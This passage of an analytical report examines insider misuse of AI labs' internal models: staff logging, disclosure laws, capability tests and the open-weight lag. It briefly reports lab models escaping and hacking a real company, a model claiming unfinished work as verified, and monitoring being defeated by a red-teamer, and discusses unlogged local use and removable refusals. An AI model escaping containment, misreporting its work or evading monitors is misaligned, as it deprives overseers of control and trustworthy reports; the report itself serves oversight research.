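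Monitoring can also slow down research. OpenAI made its first safeguards for the long-running model deliberately conservative and has been tuning them to interrupt people less often. Staff who get a great deal from these tools will resent interruptions, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues. This objection applies only to systems that step in during a session, since reading a log afterwards doesn't interrupt anyone.

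Confidentiality is a stronger objection to keeping a central store of everything researchers ask their models. The store would contain unreleased research, security weaknesses, and probably a few personal matters, so it would be worth stealing. Anyone who reviewed it would become an insider with unusually broad access. The company can restrict and log the reviewers' access, as Anthropic does for customer data from its most capable models, but it would then have one more system to run and protect.

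Finally, companies may trust the people they have vetted and hired. Researchers who feel watched may also leave for a competitor or do their thinking elsewhere. Trust probably works well for nearly all staff, but it doesn't protect against the few whom vetting missed. If a session isn't logged, an honest employee who comes under suspicion also has no way to prove what happened.

### What the laws require

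California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models all address internal use. Delaney and colleagues say the two American laws have substantially identical text. Both require a developer of frontier models to write and publish a safety framework, with necessary redactions, that covers how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". When the developer decides to use a model extensively in-house, it must review whether its protections are adequate. It must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

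An employee who used an internal model to prepare a large-scale attack would presumably fall under that wording. But the laws' only example is a model that circumvents oversight, and misuse by staff that is less than catastrophic seems to fall outside the duty. The laws also set no minimum standard. A developer has to describe its practices and then follow them, so one that never promised to search staff logs could leave them unread without departing from its stated practices.

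European law is less clear about internal use. The EU's AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the development and use of their most powerful general-purpose models, but it doesn't specify whether this includes use inside the company. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. Developers that don't sign must show compliance with the Act another way.

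Appendix 4.4 of the code, the provision closest to the insider problem, requires signatories to guard against insider threats. Its examples are models that copy themselves out of the company or carry out sabotage, but they are introduced by the word "including", so the provision covers human insiders as well. Measure 7.1 requires signatories to describe to the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 requires them to describe all their security mitigations.

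A developer could probably satisfy Measure 7.1 without revealing how many staff can open a helpful-only model. It could probably also satisfy Appendix 4.4 without logging every session, provided it had other protections. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what a developer should disclose about internal use or make public. Delaney and colleagues likewise conclude that developers keep significant discretion, especially under the American laws. Two companies with very different controls could therefore both comply, and an outsider might struggle to tell which company had which controls.

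### Who should see the insider evidence

Both groups of researchers have proposed ways to fill this gap. Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose the approximate number and seniority of the people with access to internal models, any tiers of access, the uses the company prohibits, and its acceptable-use rules for staff. Developers would also disclose whether they log interactions and whether anyone has stress-tested the safeguards. The proposal would apply to any model used for sensitive work such as AI research or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. The list includes which worrying model behaviours a company monitors but, oddly, not whether anyone checks for misuse by staff.

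Delaney and colleagues cover staff access in their confidential annex for regulators, so the public would mainly see the part about misbehaving AI. Charnock and colleagues favour publishing a general or redacted summary of staff access and passing the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers.

Developers have the strongest case for secrecy about the weak points of their monitoring systems. Anthropic described the known weaknesses of its internal monitoring only in the unredacted version of its August report, to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. Charnock and colleagues also worry about training data, since a misaligned model might learn from such details how to escape notice. Publishing a rough headcount, or saying that the company logs all use of helpful-only models, seems much less risky. It might also deter misuse, since the restaurants that adopted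 theft-monitoring software saw less theft mainly because existing workers changed their behaviour. Staff can learn about the logging from an internal notice, but a public statement is harder to drop quietly.

Insiders can still read these details when the public can't. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, and has committed in its policy to sharing the unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them. This lets staff who know how things work object if the public version is misleading, but a malicious employee may also be among the readers. So for some of the most sensitive material, Anthropic's redactions protect more against outside attackers than against the insiders Delaney and colleagues have in mind.

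A confidential annex would allow a regulator to compare companies, ask follow-up questions and notice when a company has not introduced a control it promised. But if a company published nothing about reviewing staff logs, the public could not tell whether it had no such review or had described an excellent one only to the authorities. If confidential reporting becomes the norm, public evidence on insider misuse is likely to stay thin even if the controls improve.

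### How much a self-report can establish

Company documents are fairly reliable on some points. Companies have little reason to lie about dates of internal use, which are easy to check later. Admissions are more believable still, since a company gains nothing obvious by revealing that it failed to log an employee or left a filter off for eleven months. Outsiders can also hold a company to a plan it has published. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed, whatever its competitors do, to describing its monitoring practices once models have a serious opportunity for sabotage.

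The same documents are much weaker evidence that a control works, because a company can be honestly mistaken about itself. For most of those eleven months, Anthropic would presumably have told anyone who asked that its biological classifiers were running. thezvi raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would catch seriously misbehaving models. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three real websites were broken into. Anthropic found this in its stored records, but only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review them. Anthropic has since described changes to its containment and monitoring systems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

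Publishing failures also distorts comparisons between developers. Anthropic looks worse than a company that publishes nothing, because outsiders can count the failures it reports. A more secretive developer might have better controls on its staff or none at all, and outsiders could learn very little about those controls by counting published incidents.

Outside checks help, and Anthropic has had some. METR reviewed its pilot sabotage risk report in 2025. In early 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Both exercises dealt with misbehaving models. In a comparable test for misuse by staff, trusted people would play a malicious employee to measure how often anyone noticed.

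Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers models past its threshold for automated AI research and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but had not done so for the August 2026 report. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. Anthropic also says in its October roadmap that it recently committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. If their access includes staff logs, they could find out how much internal use Anthropic records and whether anyone looks for misuse by people.

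## Tests of helpful-only and pre-release models against public ones

Companies disclose little about who can use their internal models, but they and outside testers have published more about what the models can do. An employee with access may be able to use a pre-release model that is more capable than anything on sale, or a helpful-only model that refuses less. Delaney and colleagues treat either property as reason enough for a developer to report on an internal system. One model can be both more capable and less likely to refuse, and most published tests don't separate the two.

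The advantage of greater capability ends once the company releases the model or a rival catches up. But the advantage of fewer refusals lasts as long as public models have safeguards, and it grows as those safeguards get harder to defeat.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the clearest measurements of capability. It built a simulated corporate network and tests whether a model, working alone, can complete a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI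 cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Who could use it at the time | Attempts that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The public | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Anthropic's staff, selected partners and testers | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The same | 6 of 10 |
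| GPT-5.5 | The public | 3 of 10 |

In early April, Anthropic's staff had a model that could finish an attack no public model in AISI's tests had finished. By May, a public model finished it as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had.

The newer version was probably better. Its lead of 6 to 3 is weak evidence, because two equally good models given ten attempts each would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. But it also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that capability can jump between versions of the same model without a new release. A launch date is therefore a poor guide to when staff gained an ability.

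The internal model had almost no lead on shorter, self-contained tasks. AISI's narrower set of tests includes six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Under a tight limit on how much text the models could process, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. These tests may be too easy to show a difference between the two models, but an insider whose task resembled them would have had little reason to prefer the internal one.

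The computing budget also affects the results. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each network attack, and performance was still improving at that limit. Some lab staff can probably run a model for longer than a customer can afford to, so they may get more out of the same model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI had increased the proportion of its computing power devoted to writing internal code a hundredfold in six months.

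AISI's simulation starts after the attacker has got into the network, which is roughly where an insider starts. But the simulated network is much easier to attack than a real company's, because nobody defends it, it lacks common security tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A malicious employee would probably care most about avoiding alerts, so the results are more useful for ranking models than for predicting whether one could help with a real theft.

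Internal models have broken into a real company's systems at least once. According to Transformer, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable pre-release model. Some of them therefore had both advantages, so we can't tell from the incident which one mattered. No employee was directing them to attack Hugging Face.

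AISI's trend gives a rough idea of the advantage from early access to a model. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, tasks would become about a quarter longer over the six weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement, and 2.4 times as long over the six months for which OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house. Progress comes in jumps, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend, so the lead on any given day could be much larger or close to zero.

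### What employees say about unreleased models

More recent evidence on the gap comes from reporting rather than tests. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told the Axios reporter Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think these models can be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

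This evidence is testimony from numerous sources, some with direct knowledge, so it doesn't depend on one person's account. But the sources are unnamed, and they gave no scores to show how large the gap is or which skills it covers. Some of them want companies to stop training new models, which may colour how they describe the existing ones. The sources also describe a wider gap than thezvi did three months earlier, when he called Model 2 only somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best external model.

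In the replies Mills quotes, the companies did not dispute the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills also cites public results from unreleased models, including one that an Anthropic mathematician used to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such results make a large gap in mathematics believable, though they are very different from anything a malicious insider would need.

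The sources described a debate about whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. If a company did this, its staff would keep their advantage until a rival released an equally good model.

### A trial with a helpful-only model

Anthropic tested how much a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview helps people with a difficult virology task. PhD-level biologists with no experience of weapons or biodefence had 16 hours over three days to write a complete laboratory protocol. Six had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6, and twelve had the helpful-only model. In five further runs, the helpful-only model did the task alone. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric and counted how many of 18 critical failures each contained, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

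Protocols from the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than people who had only the internet, but says only that it did better "on average" than the Opus 4.6 group. The best protocol in both the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above that.

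A third fewer critical failures is a useful gain, but the groups were small and the scores appear unstable. In an earlier trial, biologists using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than those who later used its successor. The earlier group had four days instead of three, which may explain some of the difference. The helpful-only model averaged 4.0 working alone, so the biologists did not measurably improve its results.

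The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from fewer refusals. The helpful-only Mythos Preview was newer than Opus 4.6 and had no safeguards, but the system card doesn't state whether the Opus 4.6 group had safeguards on. The 2.3-point gap reflects both differences if that group had safeguards, and only the difference in capability if it didn't. Separating the two effects would require another group using the ordinary version of Mythos Preview, with its safeguards on.

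In assessing chemical and biological risks, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. That baseline works for judging whether AI has made the world more dangerous, but it probably overstates how much an internal model adds for an insider who already has current public models.

### The same model with and without safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, and comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both have the same weights. Fable 5 is public and has extra classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8 at launch, answers instead. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and was at first available only to vetted partners.

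Anthropic found Mythos 5 and the public product, Fable 5, broadly comparable where the classifiers don't trigger, so an employee who wanted help with ordinary programming would have gained little from using Mythos 5. In cybersecurity, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, while Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8. On these topics, the safeguards limit both what customers are allowed to do and the capability available to them, and removing the safeguards lifts both limits. Anthropic also found that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible, which makes authorised access to a version without them more valuable.

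One of the blocked subjects is frontier AI development, including the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic added this classifier to avoid helping competitors, and its own researchers presumably work without it. The overlap with insider risk looks accidental, but someone planning to sabotage a training run would want help with these systems. An internal model could provide that help, whereas the public one routes such requests to Opus.

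Mythos 5 without its classifiers is still not a helpful-only model. Anthropic found that its successor, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. That version also came from an earlier stage of training than the finished model. Anthropic expected the two to have similar dangerous capabilities but didn't compare them directly. The most compliant model available to staff may therefore not be quite the most capable.

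### Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic went further than it had with Mythos Preview, saying it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. It still judged the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. To cross that threshold, a model would have to substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit.

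The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from disease. Each of six teams paired a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

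Anthropic suggests that the model removed the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but there were only six teams, and if rankings were pure luck, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team had Mythos 5, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it, or whether a public model would have removed that advantage just as well. The teams used the finished model because it was unlikely to refuse anything in the task, so the result concerns only capability.

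Two other trials tested harmful planning. In one, seven PhD chemists with model access did significantly better than three with only the internet. In the other, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the work, but checking found critical gaps in all of their plans. Reviewers found that the model was weak at original ideas and tended to extend a user's flawed plan instead of challenging it.

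Anthropic has a commercial reason to play down such dangers, which makes its admission more credible. But the admission concerns expert teams with money and laboratories, and the uplift that worries Anthropic in biology may not carry over to a disgruntled employee working alone on a laptop to steal files or tamper with code.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The trials above graded written plans, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a larger randomised trial that measured whether people could do the work. The investigators assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt five hands-on tasks with or without language models. They did not know who was in which group, and they registered their statistical plan before finding out. Access to the models had no significant effect on the trial's main outcome.

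This is the best-designed study of the group, and it gives reason not to treat high scores on paper as practical ability. Anthropic also acknowledges that much could go wrong in the laboratory even with a perfect written protocol. But a non-significant result doesn't establish that the models gave no help, and Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, well before Mythos Preview. The trial also compared people with and without access to a language model, so it couldn't measure the advantage of an internal model over a public one.

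The difficulties novices face in laboratory work apply only partly to an insider at an AI company. A model can't do the physical work of an experiment, but it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. No human took part in AISI's network attack. AISI's results are therefore probably the better guide for work done entirely on computers, even though its test had no defenders. An insider's closest equivalent to the novice's lack of practical experience is probably not knowing the company's own systems.

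### Lab staff as the missing test subjects

No known published trial has measured AI lab staff doing a malicious insider's tasks, with or without an internal model. Anthropic recruited biologists, and Hong and colleagues recruited novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also studied people new to biology, even though all its tasks were on computers. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python.

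It isn't clear which way this skews the results. Anthropic found that getting the best scientific performance from Mythos 5 took a lot of skill with language models as well as scientific knowledge, so it paired its biologists with language-model experts. Staff at an AI company are unusually good at using models, so they might gain more than the volunteers did. On the other hand, several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one cautioned that users are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field. A senior engineer who wants to misuse systems they built might gain very little.

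The closest evidence on lab staff comes from their legitimate work. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished Mythos 5 inside the company, using Claude to find the problems. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, particularly the senior ones. An engineer doing legitimate work can usually catch such mistakes and try again. They would be a bigger problem for someone working in secret with only one chance, especially someone without the skill to check the answer. People who lack that skill also have the most to gain from the help.

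A test of this problem would give the same mock insider tasks to people with the skills of lab staff, in an environment with working monitoring. Different groups would use either a public or a pre-release model, with or without safeguards. Comparing their results would show how much of the benefit came from greater capability and how much from fewer refusals, and the monitoring records would show how often anyone noticed the misuse. The test would also need a group using an open-weight model with its refusals removed, because staff could get the same compliance from such a model outside the company, with lower capability as the only disadvantage.

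## Tests of open-weight models that can be run privately

How well an open-weight model can replace a helpful-only model depends on how far the best open-weight models trail closed models. It also depends on hardware, because the best open-weight models are far too big for an ordinary home computer, and those that fit are weaker.

### Records and safeguards after the download

A locally run model leaves no record with a provider, because neither the question nor the answer has to leave the user's machine. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, counts private hosting among the real benefits of open weights. The machine may still hold traces of the exchange, but whoever controls the machine controls those traces. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) points out that running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, because logging,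 disk security and telemetry still matter.

The user also gains control of the safeguards. AISI notes that once a developer has released the weights, it can never fix weak protections or withdraw the model. According to AISI, anyone who holds the weights can often easily reverse the remaining refusal training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also states that people who host such a model themselves can get round even robust safeguards. Altered versions circulate too, so users need not alter the model themselves. A threat model for lab staff should therefore assume that an open-weight model's refusals offer almost no protection.

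Some leading models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests from CAISI, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the same test.

### How Epoch AI computes the lag

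Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day in question, and the four-month figure is the average of these daily lags.

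"Not significantly better" is a generous test. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from resampled benchmark results. It treats an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

The two tests give different results for Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. Epoch's table gives it a score of 151.6, compared with 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. K2.6 was at least five months behind at release on the stricter test, but on the generous one it may already have matched Gemini 3 Pro, because the uncertainty ranges around the two scores overlap heavily.

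Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. The index also leaves out closed models without enough public results, including some that companies never release. The second reason matters most for insiders, because a downloaded model would have to replace the unreleased one. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, and a head start like that adds to any lag between public models.

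### Larger lags on private tests

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from exam research and treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

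On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. So if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed as well as closed models that were only two months old. CAISI tested it on benchmarks chosen before seeing the results, including some that are not public, and found that it performed more like GPT-5, from August 2025. On a well-known public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The PortBench result is probably more relevant, because programming is closer to what a malicious insider at an AI company would want help with.

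*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months gives about eight, the same as CAISI's figure for V4 Pro, though one match could be luck. The analysis also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them in a degraded form. Degraded hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI itself ran V4 Pro on cloud hardware and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

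It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, slightly less than its figure for 2026. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes CAISI's V4 result as showing a widening gap. But GLM-5.2, which came out two months after V4 Pro, matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on CAISI's overall measure, a lag of six months rather than eight. Individual releases can therefore shift the estimate by more than the trend people are trying to detect.

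### Cyber skills

AISI reported a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish, including the 32-step attack on which Mythos Preview did very well. Results varied by model and type of task.

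| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Closest closed model or date | Lag | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | AISI |
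| GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | GPT-5 | 8 months | CAISI |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. In the network attack simulations, V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was already behind the cyber frontier when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked cyber skill or lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so its results may slightly understate their ability.

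AISI warns against inferring other capabilities from these results, and the table supports the warning. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks but six months behind in general ability. The cyber figure therefore doesn't reliably show how well the model could help with other tasks, such as tampering with a training run.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Moonshot model from July 2026. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts; in earlier tests, only closed models had finished it. Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. It never gained full control over what the target program ran, while the best closed models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

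Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In early April, only Anthropic's staff and partners had a model that could complete this attack. By late summer a downloadable model could do it too, though much less reliably. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. This is near the top of AISI's range, so the gap may have stopped narrowing after July, but the two organisations use different tests.

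When CAISI measured the capability of the American closed models, it switched off external safeguards such as classifiers. The comparison is therefore closer to what staff might have inside a company than to what a customer gets. A customer with a personal account who asks a cyber question may get a refusal or an answer from an older model. Someone who uses a large open-weight model instead of a personal account may therefore lose much less capability than these lags suggest, and might lose none on some blocked subjects.

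### How much memory a model needs

AISI and CAISI tested models that need data-centre hardware. Whether a person can run a model at home depends first on memory, because the machine has to hold all the weights. The amount needed is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

because there are eight bits in a byte. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Users can round the parameters to fewer bits, which is called quantisation and saves memory at some risk to quality.

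| Bits per parameter | Model with 30 billion parameters | Model with 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60 GB | 2,000 GB |
| 8 | 30 GB | 1,000 GB |
| 4 | 15 GB | 500 GB |

The actual requirement is somewhat higher, since the machine also needs memory for the conversation and its other software. Rounding to 8 bits seems to have little effect on performance. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 that way and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

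The cheapest new laptops have 8 to 16 GB of memory, according to *LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for language teaching on low-cost computers. A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would use almost all of 16 GB, so it needs a laptop with more memory, perhaps 32 GB. A trillion-parameter model is far too large for a laptop.

**Workstations.** A desktop with a top gaming graphics card, which has about 32 GB of fast memory, can comfortably hold the 30-billion-parameter model. With a smaller card, the computer can split the model between the card and ordinary memory. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) describes running a 32-billion-parameter model of about 21 GB this way on a machine with a 12 GB card. The model ran slowly, but splitting it did not change its answers. An enthusiast could load a trillion-parameter model on a very expensive workstation with half a terabyte of ordinary memory, though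 it would probably run slowly.

Very few people own a machine that can run the most capable open-weight models, although anyone may download them. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre card, has 80 GB of memory and is unsuitable for home use, according to the hardware seller D-Central. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter but not at 8. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits it needs 1,400 GB, or at least 18 H100s.

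### Speed on home machines

A model that fits on a computer may still be too slow for some work. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on two ordinary computers without using their graphics cards. The faster one produced 2.4 tokens a second and the slower one 0.6, which the paper calls "overnight-batch" speed. An answer of 700 tokens, or about 500 words, would take about five minutes on the faster computer and nearly twenty on the slower one.

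Some newer models avoid much of this delay by using only a small part of the network for each token. They still need memory for all their parameters but do far fewer calculations. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (2026) reports that one such model, with 35 billion parameters, produced 33 tokens a second on a laptop whose graphics card had only 8 GB of memory. At that speed, the same answer would take about 20 seconds.

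That is fast enough for questions and answers, but slow for long autonomous tasks. At 33 tokens a second, generating the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for each simulated network attack would take 35 days. The actual time would be shorter, because much of that total is earlier text that the model reprocesses, which is faster than generating new text. Still, a home computer is much better suited to advising a person than to doing weeks of work on its own. Most insiders would presumably want advice anyway, since they already have the access that a simulated attacker has to gain.

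### How far home-sized models trail

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a model running on one top gaming graphics card that costs under $2,500 could match the best models from six to twelve months earlier. For instance, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series scored 53 on a general index in July 2025, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Epoch warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

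This estimate is more than a year old, but Epoch AI's newer scores allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, has an ECI score of 144.9. In Epoch's record of frontier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025. So a model small enough to run at home was about eleven months behind the frontier, towards the upper end of the earlier range. The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 141 to 151 for the Qwen model. Its score is also for the version Alibaba hosts, and a copy rounded to 4 bits might do a little worse.

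By the same scores, home hardware accounts for the smaller part of the gap with the best closed model. When Qwen 3.5 Flash came out, the best closed model in Epoch's table, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 156.6, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, had 148.2, about eight points lower. A model that fits at home was only about three points below that, though the real difference is larger if benchmark tuning inflates small models' scores. Even so, an employer would be unwise to rely on the cost of hardware to keep good help out of reach.

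None of the AISI or CAISI cyber results above comes from a home-sized model. An eleven-month lag on a general index can't substitute for such a result, for the same reason AISI gives against extending its own results. This is a serious gap in the evidence for insider risk, because home-sized models are the ones whose use the fewest people could observe. An evaluator could fill it by running the same cyber tasks on models of about 30 billion parameters, at the precision and speed that a good desktop allows.

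### Company clusters, rented machines and personal hardware

Staff could run an open-weight model in three places, and each allows a different size of model and leaves different records.

A company cluster can run any open-weight model. Researchers at AI companies have ordinary reasons to do this, such as comparing a rival's model with their own. The employer owns the machines and can log what runs on them, although Anthropic's unlogged agent shows that owning a cluster does not guarantee a log. For a security team, an open-weight model on the company's cluster is more like an internal model than like an open-weight model on a home computer.

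A private customer can run the largest open models by renting servers with data-centre GPUs from a cloud company. The cloud company will normally know who pays for a machine and when it runs, but it has no particular reason to record what the customer asks a model on that machine, and it wouldn't ordinarily report to the customer's employer. Many companies also sell access to open-weight models that they host themselves. The host receives every prompt and can keep it, so using one of these services is more like using a personal account with an outside provider, with whatever safeguards the host chooses to add.

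These hosted services can be cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, while the closed Claude models it used for comparison cost $85. Price is therefore no more of a barrier to using the largest open models than to using a personal account.

Running a model on personal hardware limits the user to smaller models but leaves no record with anyone else. In the invented example of an insider choosing among sources, the insider could also run a large open model on a rented server. It would be more capable than the model on the home computer but somewhat more exposed, because a company would hold a billing record that investigators could later request. This option weakens the effect of logging the internal model, since the rented server could handle some tasks that are too hard for the home computer.

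### What a lag in months means when the frontier moves

Converting a lag in months into a gap in ability requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a four-month lag equals fewer than five points, yet Epoch measured an average gap of eight. The four-month figure uses a generous test for having caught up, which probably explains much of the difference. The stricter test gives a lag of six months, or seven points.

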